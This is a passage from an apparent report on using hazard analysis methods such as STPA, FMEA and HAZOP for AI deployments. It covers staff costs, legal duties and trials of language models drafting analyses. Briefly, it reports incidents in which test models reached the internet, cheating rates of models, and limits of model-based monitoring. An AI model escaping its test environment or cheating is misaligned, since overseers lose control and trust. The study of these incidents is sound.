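Some of the assumptions behind an analysis can be checked while the system is running, and Anthropic's search for incidents shows why this is worth doing. The company first examined about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It had overlooked another set of tests with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. A program that regularly tried to contact an outside address from inside each test environment could have exposed the mistake within a day.

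The hospital could likewise monitor how often doctors open the medication chart before signing, and whether the vendor's model has changed. If the analysts assumed that doctors open the chart for nine notes in ten but they actually open it for three in ten, the analysts need to revisit every scenario that relies on the doctor's check.

Monitoring becomes difficult when it requires judgement. Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and an automatic first stage selected 9.2 million for closer review. Reading one a minute would take a person about 77 working years, so the company used Claude to review them. The company found no further incidents of similar severity, but that conclusion depends on one model's ability to recognise other models' misbehaviour.

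Monitoring may also come too late. According to Carlucci and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring agents by reviewing each session after it ends. Such a review can reveal a false assumption, but it can't prevent the first harm. Analysts also can't monitor an assumption they haven't written down. The hospital's analysts would probably never have listed the assumption that a summary would be as alarming as the record, because they took it for granted.

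### A new analysis for each new model

Models from the same developer can behave quite differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A customer who switched from Neon to Hydrogen would be using a model that cheated more than twice as often in these tests, which they might not expect from two models in the same family.

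Losses and hazards describe the deployment, so they mostly remain valid when the model is replaced, as do unsafe control actions by people. The analysts should review loss scenarios that involve the model. They should also review FMEA scores for occurrence and detection, because these describe the old model's errors and how easily people noticed them. If the new model can do things the old one could not, such as open links or send messages, the analysts should add arrows for those actions to the control diagram.

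Given what Betley and colleagues found, fine-tuning should also count as a change of model, however small the set of examples. For a hospital or an insurer, all this depends on the vendor announcing its changes. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the analysis goes out of date and nobody records when.

A team may find no constraint that works regardless of the cause, and no feedback that is independent of the model. The right decision may then be not to deploy the model. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about highly advanced AI that people might be unable to control at all. They say drawing the control structure could still be worthwhile, because it could show the designers that they should not build the system.

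## Cost, staffing and legal duties

Repeating an analysis for each new setting or model takes staff time. Practitioners at AI companies have described what would make this difficult, and a few organisations have recorded how long their analyses took.

### What practitioners said in 2022

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. The research team invited people whose work it knew, then asked each participant to recommend others. This is a practical way to find specialists, but it favours people who already take such risks seriously. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, before ChatGPT came out and the EU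 adopted its AI Act, so they reflect an earlier stage of the industry.

The participants did not share a definition of risk. Some meant harm to users or society, others meant a breach of their company's AI principles, and fewer meant a violation of human rights. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews. Assessors usually began by listing possible harms, drawing on research into similar products and their own brainstorming. This is close to starting from a harm taxonomy. Engineers then ran tests that one of them called "bespoke for every project". After launch, companies had no rigorous way of finding harms and relied on reports from users, journalists and outside auditors.

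The interviewer explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, and a ten-minute discussion followed. Participants agreed that either method would give their work a better structure. Some already did exercises that resembled FMEA. Many liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses, and some found its four types of unsafe control action helpful.

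None of the people who praised the methods was an expert in safety engineering, so their praise shows only that the methods make a good first impression. The methods are also easy to get wrong. The paper's summary of FMEA assigns a high detection score to failures that are likely to be detected, which is the reverse of normal practice. A team that followed it would give higher priority to the failures it was most likely to catch.

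Participants' accounts of the obstacles are better evidence, because they were describing their own jobs. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment could delay a launch. The people who found a problem often had no authority to fix it. One manager had a month to build a dataset for testing a product. Another said the people best able to assess a project's risks were generally outside the team, and that finding and briefing them was expensive.

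Participants expected STPA to need more training and more coordination between teams than FMEA, and they wanted concrete evidence of what it delivered before they tried it. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". The second step of STPA is to write down a model of the entire system, and a research scientist had found it very difficult to get anyone to do this for a machine-learning system.

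Participants also questioned how either method would work for a model with many uses or no defined use, such as a large language model. Rismani and colleagues agree that the results of an analysis may not hold in another context. This is a serious problem for the vendor of the summariser in the constructed example, but less so for the hospital and the insurer, which can each analyse one defined use.

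An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, with eight participants, was more pessimistic. According to Rismani and colleagues, Martelaro's team concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, and blamed weak incentives, the pace of the industry and a tendency to underestimate the work involved.

### Hours and team sizes

Google has published more than most companies about using STPA on software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a Google pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. Falzone and Thomas wrote that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", presumably because Google would have fixed the defects the engineers found.

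The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not harm from AI. The incident count was also retrospective. Analysts who know how a service failed can easily recognise the cause in their list, and nobody can know whether managers would have fixed that defect in time. The staff time is uncertain too. Two people working full-time for five months would spend about 1,600 hours, so the pilot took roughly 400 hours if they gave it a quarter of their time and 800 if they gave it half.

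A later example cost much less. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes a program that adds road closures to Google Maps. Colleagues had reviewed and approved the design. The program compared each new file of closures with the previous one and added whatever was new. If it failed to add a closure, the next comparison would not treat it as new, so the closure would never appear and Maps would send drivers down a closed road, for example into a parade.

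Klein and the developers found three gaps in the first hour and a half. Five engineers eventually found and fixed seven design flaws in about 27 hours of combined work. The fixes only required rewriting the design document because nobody had built the program yet. Klein estimates that they had examined about 20% of the control structure. He says Google engineers rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so much to fix in the first fifth.

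Stopping early suits a company that can correct a map within minutes, but a hospital that stopped after seven flaws might miss a fatal one in the other 80%. Klein's colleague Jeffrey Snover acknowledges that Google has departed from the MIT approach, which he considers right for nuclear plants but impractical for commercial software. Google also ranks its findings, mainly by the cost of preventing a scenario but also by the number of ways it could occur. This avoids inventing probabilities, but it could put a cheap fix for a nuisance ahead of an expensive fix for a serious danger.

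More complex systems take longer to analyze. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) puts the effort at "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and reports hundreds of scenarios across several systems. A 2021 outage at Google helps justify that effort. A program that trims unused computing capacity received a wrong figure and scheduled a drastic cut for a critical service. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the engineers received no warning that the cut was pending, and the service went down.

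Google has also applied STPA to a programme that selects training materials on generative AI for its staff. Ram and Holthaus (2025) report in *STPA for program management* that two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week for four months. They describe the result as accurate but not exhaustive. The analysis led to stronger support from senior managers and better feedback on the materials, but it did not examine what the AI itself might do.

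The table compares these records with analyses from earlier sections.

| Analysis | People | Effort | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google pilot | 2 | Part-time for 5 months | Service reliability |
| Google road closures | 5 | About 27 hours, including fixes | About 20% of the control structure |
| Google training programme | 3 | About 50 hours | Not exhaustive |
| Image generator | 1, with comments from 3 others | 10 to 12 hours for each of six analyses | Part of each scope; excludes workshops and interviews |
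| Ethos radiotherapy system | 7 | An hour's meeting each month for a year, plus several hours' work between meetings | 119 control actions |
| Synchrony radiotherapy system | 8 | 200 to 250 hours, estimated for an experienced team | 21 control actions |

Most of the variation probably comes from how much each team covered and which hours it counted. None of the teams measured how many hours a taxonomy-based review of the same system would have taken.

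### Training and supervision

Analysts need time to learn the method as well as to apply it. Thomas (2024) estimates in *STPA Introduction* that proficiency takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. Mylius expects someone who already works in system safety to need a few weeks of training or private study.

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) recommends two to five days of classes and then a first project with an experienced facilitator. It reports that the US Air Force followed these steps in about one to two weeks before a flight test of an AI-piloted aircraft. In that test, in July 2023, neural networks trained by trial and error flew a large drone (Bowers and Thomas, 2024, *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*). A short analysis is therefore possible even for a dangerous machine, at least for an organisation with expert help and a test team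 that already knows the aircraft.

Thomas and Young also describe a government that paid talented engineers for several years to apply STPA to an important information system and was disappointed with the results. Auditors compared the work with SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA published in March 2025, using a worksheet of 70 items scored from 0 to 3. Of the 68 items that applied, 57 scored 0, and the project earned 12 of a possible 204 points, or about 6%. The engineers had used STPA's vocabulary but left out most of its required activities.

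The auditors attributed the low score to the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for reviews. The score is slightly unfair, as they acknowledge, because the standard did not exist for much of the project. Thomas helped develop STPA and Young created a version of it for security, so both had an interest in blaming the execution rather than the method. But even on their account, capable engineers can spend years on STPA without doing it properly, so a buyer should budget for supervision.

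Classes alone may not be enough to get engineers to use STPA. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes the company's efforts to teach the method since 2021, when it held a first class for 40 people. Software engineers found stories about crashed spacecraft interesting but could not see how they applied to their own work, so the trainers switched to examples from Google. In a two-day workshop, seven participants brought seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful advice. A three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

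Google responded by offering short introductions first and preparing recorded lessons with homework, so that engineers start analysing their own system as they learn and an expert joins later. A smaller organisation might do better to train one or two facilitators thoroughly and have them work with each department, whose staff would supply knowledge of the job.

### An estimate for ten deployments

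Suppose an insurance group uses the summariser in ten departments, including health claims, travel claims and complaints. All the figures here are assumptions, though the 200 hours for a first full STPA is at the lower end of the Synchrony estimate.

| Part of the STPA | First department | Each later department | What the later department must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | 20 hours | 5 hours | Check for losses that are new, such as a missed legal deadline |
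| Control structure | 50 hours | 30 hours | Draw its own staff, software and feedback |
| Unsafe control actions | 50 hours | 35 hours | Work out when its own decisions are dangerous |
| Loss scenarios | 60 hours | 45 hours | Explain how its own workload and screens contribute |
| Review and report | 20 hours | 15 hours | Agree on changes and who will make them |
| Total | 200 hours | 130 hours | |

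Every department can reuse the description of the vendor and the model, the scenarios for how the model goes wrong, and the templates. In the complaints department, the group would still have to find out that staff must answer within a fixed period and that the summary often omits the date a letter arrived.

The ten analyses take 200 + 9 × 130 = 1,370 hours. Training two facilitators for 40 hours each adds 80 hours, and a day's introduction for three people in each department adds 240, for a total of 1,690. Without reuse, the total would be 2,320 hours. For a taxonomy-based review, four people might spend an afternoon on each department, or 160 hours in all. At $100 an hour, the STPA would cost $169,000 and the taxonomy review $16,000.

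An intermediate plan would use the taxonomy in all ten departments, with a full STPA in the two where mistakes do the most harm and a partial 30-hour STPA, much like Google's, in the other eight.

| Intermediate plan | Hours |
|---|---|
| Taxonomy review in ten departments | 160 |
| Training for two facilitators | 80 |
| Full STPA in two departments, with introductions | 378 |
| Partial STPA in eight departments | 240 |
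| Total | 858 |

This costs about half as much as ten full analyses. The group may choose the wrong two departments, because it has to choose before analysing any of them.

Reuse saves more when the vendor changes the model. If the facilitators review the shared scenarios once, in 20 hours, and each of the ten departments spends five hours checking its own safeguards, an update takes 70 hours. Ten separate reviews of 25 hours each would take 250. But a mistake in the shared analysis affects all ten departments, for example if the facilitators overlook that the model tends to drop the last pages of a long file.

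Mylius expects many parts of an STPA to be reusable across deployments, and recommends that AI companies run a small pilot and record its cost. No one has yet measured how much they could reuse. Reuse would save less for a vendor that serves both hospitals and insurers, because these customers share a model but have few losses and almost no staff procedures in common.

If a faulty deployment would cost the group $500,000 in repayments and fines, the extra $153,000 for the full STPA pays for itself once the STPA is about 31 percentage points more likely than the taxonomy review to prevent one such failure. That calculation includes only the insurer's money. The harm to a claimant who goes without treatment while she appeals does not appear in the group's accounts, which is one reason to regulate such deployments by law.

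### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and update the analysis with what it learns after the system goes on sale. It must also test the system against metrics set in advance and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The article does not list harms or prescribe a method, so a provider could use STPA, FMEA or a well-documented taxonomy review.

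The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Even then, Article 9 may not apply to either summariser. The Act's list includes assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance but does not mention handling claims. The hospital's tool might be covered if it were a medical device, but software that only summarises records probably is not one. The Act classifies systems largely by purpose, so an office tool can fall outside the strictest rules even if its errors could injure someone.

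A separate article requires something closer to an analysis of the use context. Public bodies and some private users, including insurers that use AI to price life or health cover, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, the people it may affect, the likely harms, the human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong. In similar cases they may rely on an earlier assessment, which saves work but makes copying that could hide a local problem more likely.

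The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, requires every company to consider the same four risks that OpenAI's governance framework lists, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Under the code, companies should also search for other risks through a structured process and write scenarios for the ones they identify. An STPA could supply those scenarios, but a less formal exercise could too.

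California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a short list of catastrophes but lets each company choose how to assess them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That is far more harm than a wrong discharge note would cause. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks, including those from using the models internally.

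NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and suits the hospital and the insurer better. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation describes the system's purpose, users and setting before it identifies risks, much as a hazard analysis team would. The later profile for generative AI adds the list of 12 risks.

| Law or framework | Who it applies to | List of harms | Process |
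|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | No | Yes, throughout the system's life |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Signatories with the most advanced models | Four named risks | Yes, including a search for others |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A short definition of catastrophic risk | Yes, of the company's own design |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Any organisation that chooses to use them | 12 risks, in the profile | Yes, starting from the context |

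None of the four requires FMEA, HAZOP or STPA, but a contract can. According to Thomas and Young, some government bodies, large organisations and supply chains now require STPA, and SAE International wrote J3307 partly so that contracts could refer to it. A hospital could require a vendor to provide its control structure and loss scenarios, which would shorten the hospital's own analysis.

Legal duties do not ensure that anyone does the work. Oskrochi and colleagues found that most of the digital health deployments in England on which they had information lacked the required safety cases. Companies may also fear what a thorough analysis would reveal. Rismani and colleagues interviewed a programme manager who described teams that struggled to decide what was fair enough, and wondered whether a wrong decision would make them liable. In *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (2025), experts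 from aviation regulators warn that without clear policies on newer methods, companies have little or no incentive to tell regulators about the safety concerns those methods uncover.

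## Language models as hazard analysts

Much of the staff time in a hazard analysis goes into repetitive writing, which language models do quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that analysts of a small system with 20 control actions may have to write up 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of STPA's four types per control action. If each of those has four loss scenarios, they must also write 320 scenarios.

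Fraunhofer IKS reports in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that when a language model is simply asked to list hazards, its answers are often inconsistent in structure and hard to trace. FMEA, HAZOP and STPA break the request into many small questions, such as what happens if the ward doctor signs a discharge note too early. Someone who knows the ward can check each answer in a few minutes. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) chose STPA for an early trial partly because its four types of unsafe control action supply the wording of the questions and its control structure gives the model a description of the system.

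### STPA with ChatGPT and GPT-4o

Diemert and Weber used a simple water heater as the system to analyze, and two analysts experienced in STPA judged the answers. Later summaries of the result differ. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that 64% of the answers contained useful information, while Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that fewer than half were correct. Both could be right, since an answer can contain useful information and still be partly wrong.

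In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPAs of a car's emergency brakes and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded in the later journal version that ChatGPT was too unreliable to work without human intervention, but that a carefully designed collaboration could outperform human experts. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without human help. Both models failed to build on their own earlier answers, which is a serious fault when each step of a method depends on the one before.

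Raeisdanaei and colleagues left the first two steps of STPA to engineers, who define the losses and hazards and draw the control diagram. The software sends GPT-4o the losses and hazards, an image of the diagram, and a few examples. GPT-4o then drafts the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and an engineer deletes bad entries and adds missing ones. The software stores every entry with its links, so a developer can trace a requirement back to the loss that justifies it.

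The researchers tested the drafting on an aircraft braking system from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They rated 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

The result for loss scenarios is far too high. The prompt included example hazards from the handbook for other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. One scenario in this analysis of aircraft brakes was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". The annotators accepted all 22, although the researchers had defined a scenario as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system. If those 22 are counted as incorrect, 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) were correct and useful. Some of those 27 barely explain anything, such as one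 in which a wing fails and the aircraft therefore loses its structural integrity.

GPT-4o's training data may also have included the handbook's examples, as the researchers acknowledge. A hospital's own discharge process would be a harder test. No one counted the hazards that GPT-4o missed.

GPT-4o did better at a narrower task, deciding which hazards could lead to which losses. It agreed with the handbook on 66 of 75 hazard-loss pairs, and in the other nine it proposed a link that the handbook lacks. At least one of those links looks right, the one between unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation and physical injury to a non-patient.

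### An STPA of the analysis tool

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can itself contribute to an accident, for example by inventing a safety standard. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and applied STPA to it.

In their tool, a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates four slots for every control action, one for each type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a type, though it may leave a control action out of the diagram. The researchers ran five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o's analyses averaged 45 slots and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 183, which implies about 11 and 46 control actions per system, although both sets of analyses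 were complete for their own diagrams.

Eight automatic validators then check the draft. They flag vague words such as "adequate", claims of certainty, missing links and standards not on a reference list. If they find errors, the tool blocks PDFs and emails unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it. These checks catch sloppy writing but can't determine whether an entry is true. At the hospital, "the screen must show the medication chart within two seconds" would pass even if the screen showed another patient's chart.

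The tool can also compare drafts from several models. An early version matched entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller different names. The current version matches entries that share enough words, so it still misses paraphrases such as "the handler refuses the claim" and "the assessor rejects the application". When the researchers matched losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints by meaning, agreement rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. Reported agreement between models, or between a model and an expert, therefore means little unless the matching rule is also given.

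For the STPA of the tool itself, the controllers were the language model, the validators, the voting software, the check before export and the engineer on call. The hazards included

- a call to the model that nobody logs
- a change of model or instructions between runs that nobody records
- a report that goes out with unresolved errors
- a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis.

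The researchers derived eight rules for running the tool from these, in addition to 21 rules for writing the analysis. None of the eight would stop an engineer from approving a neat draft that omits a fatal hazard, although two of the writing rules require the model to ask for review and invite challenges.

Tetteh and colleagues then tested whether models would arrive at the same rules by analysing the tool. A keyword search found all eight operating rules and 18 of the 21 writing rules in the combined analyses of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found three operating rules and 12 writing rules in those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All these prompts already contained the rules, so the test partly measured whether the models repeated them. With no rules in the prompt, the analyses of the two GPT models matched six of the eight operating rules, twice as many as with the full set. The researchers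 conclude that the model's ability is the limiting factor, but the long prompt may have hindered the weaker models just as much.

The writing rules showed their clearest benefit on 20 requests that the researchers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations. With the rules, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, whereas a general set of principles for AI behaviour made almost no difference. The researchers wrote the scoring guide themselves and had no safety engineers score the same answers. They report that their earlier finding that stronger rules led to more complete coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

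### HAZOP worksheets that look right

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with an expert's. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets share a layout and vocabulary, so a worksheet can score high on similarity even when its scenarios are wrong.

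Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but only about 13 of those would be valid even at the highest validity rate in the study. The suggested safeguards were mostly procedures. Radiotherapy teams also preferred procedures to redesign, so a hospital that relied on a model's suggestions could give tired staff even more checks to do.

The worksheets were cheap, at $0.011 each for Llama. In another trial, Liang and Sin (2026) generated about 200 rows in 20 minutes (*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*). They had no industrial worksheets to check the rows against. They expect engineers to review rows instead of drafting them. At five minutes a row, that review would take one person about 17 hours, or a team of four working together about 67 person-hours.

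### New failure modes for an AI treatment planner

The most useful FMEA trial is *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether language models could add to existing analyses of the Radiation Planning Assistant, the automated radiotherapy tool for which an earlier team had listed 290 failure modes. Physicists, software developers and quality engineers who knew the tool well each prompted one of four models in their own way, and some supplied the user manual.

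The models produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed. The experts gave three of these an RPN above 125, their threshold for high risk. In the first, staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it. In the second, everyone leaves a review to someone else, and in the third, nobody is assigned to check the outlines of organs.

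These are good findings, but the highest-ranked one is close to "necessary physics QA not performed", which the earlier team had already listed. Nair and colleagues count it as new because its cause is confusion over roles rather than too much trust in automation. They also had no comparison group that searched again without a model, and experienced staff might have found some of the 79 by returning to the subject. The study counted only new failure modes, so the models may also have missed many of the earlier ones.

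The experts scored the 79 failure modes without looking at the models' scores.

| Average score | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Occurrence | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Difficulty of detection | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| RPN | 36 | 110 |

The difference in averages matters more because the two rankings of the failures agreed little more than they would by chance (0.53, where chance would produce 0.5). A hospital could use these models to suggest failures, but their scores would be almost no help in choosing which to fix first.

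Two groups of users in South Africa then reviewed the highest-ranked failures. They considered several plausible but unlikely in their own clinics, where physicists check each plan and a doctor then reviews it. The models could not have accounted for these checks unless someone had described them in the input.

### Losing the setting

Car makers use a related method called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). For each driving situation, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A table in ISO 26262 converts the ratings into a level of safety effort. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that accelerates unexpectedly, and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them.

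The models nearly always identified the people at risk. They were much worse at describing how the accident would unfold: their best average score for matching the experts' account was 0.20 out of 1. They often left out the bend, the slippery surface or the surrounding traffic, which distinguish one setting from another. In one example, the experts described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model mentioned only a straight urban road. The published scenario includes the distance but not the slope, so the experts may have used information the model did not receive.

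The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of 1 for the final safety level, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A few fixed rules, such as rating severity highest whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When the models were asked to write out their reasoning first, the share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures rose from 15% to 41%.

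Most of the STPA and HAZOP trials used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may make fewer errors. But the HARA trial used more recent models, so model age does not explain all the weaknesses.

### Asking a model how models fail

A language model may be a poor analyst of a system that contains a similar model. If raters preferred reassuring text when both models were trained, the analyst model may accept the summariser's softened account of a major haemorrhage as fair and never list such wording as a hazard.

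None of the trials above measured whether models share blind spots, but there is indirect evidence that they do. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five models from different developers sets of sensor readings. The models almost always noticed when one reading passed its limit. When several readings rose together but each stayed below its own limit, all five consistently failed to give a precautionary warning, so a vote among them would not have caught the error. The task was monitoring, not hazard analysis, but an STPA also depends on noticing how several tolerable conditions combine. Agreement between Tetteh and colleagues' stronger pair is even weaker evidence of correctness, because both models came from Anthropic.

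The hospital could test for a shared blind spot by giving doctors and several models the same 100 notes, 50 softened and 50 accurate, along with the original records. If the doctors flagged 80% of the softened notes and the models flagged 20%, the hospital would know not to leave that part of the analysis to a model.

Published harm taxonomies are probably in the models' training data, so their entries can turn up in what looks like an analysis of one deployment. The fourth-ranked failure in the radiotherapy trial was biased output for particular ethnic groups, a standard entry in such taxonomies. It was a useful reminder because the constructed FMEA, HAZOP and STPA of the summariser had all missed that kind of harm. But a hospital could mistake a general list for a local analysis. For example, "The summariser provides a draft when the draft contains false information [H-1]" has all five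 parts of an unsafe control action but adds nothing to the taxonomy entry "false information".

A reviewer can check for this by replacing the hospital's terms with the insurer's. If 60 of 80 entries remain equally plausible, the hospital mostly has a taxonomy in STPA's format, and it would do better to consult the taxonomy directly. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a toolkit that does this by combining a database of failures from earlier FMEAs with a language model that helps staff discuss them.

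### Reviewing a draft and finding what it lacks

People still have to describe the system, because only the ward's staff know that the medication chart is on another screen. They also have to reject false entries, set priorities and look for hazards that the model's draft omits. Siddique argues that reading the draft makes this last task harder because reviewers adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt their own ideas if the draft does not include them. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

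Siddique estimates the effect by assuming that a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%.

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| A person reviews the model's draft | 68% |
| A person does the analysis and the model only formats it | 84% |
| Three people and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| A person does the analysis, then the model suggests additions | 90% |

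These figures illustrate an argument and are not measurements. The last two are not comparable, because only Siddique's calculation for three people allows for hazards that everyone misses. The warning about drafts is more robust. On the same assumptions, a reviewer would need to keep about two thirds of the normal ability to spot missing hazards (0.20 ÷ (0.35 × 0.85) = 0.67) to match a person working without a model. It therefore makes sense for staff to write their own list before seeing the model's.

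Evidence about the time saved is thin. Siddique notes that some vendors and consultants claim reductions of 60% to 80% in certification effort. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) report that experts at Idaho National Laboratory expect a saving of about 50% in drafting one chapter, which describes a nuclear test facility and gives an overview of its safety case. Hazard analysis requires more judgement than writing such a description.

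In the constructed insurance group, a full STPA of each later department took 130 hours, including 80 for unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. If a model drafted both and checking took half as long as writing, the group would save 40 hours per department, or 31%. If staff first spent ten hours on their own search, the saving would fall to 30 hours, or 23%. A model that produced four times as many entries could eliminate the saving, because someone would have to read them all.
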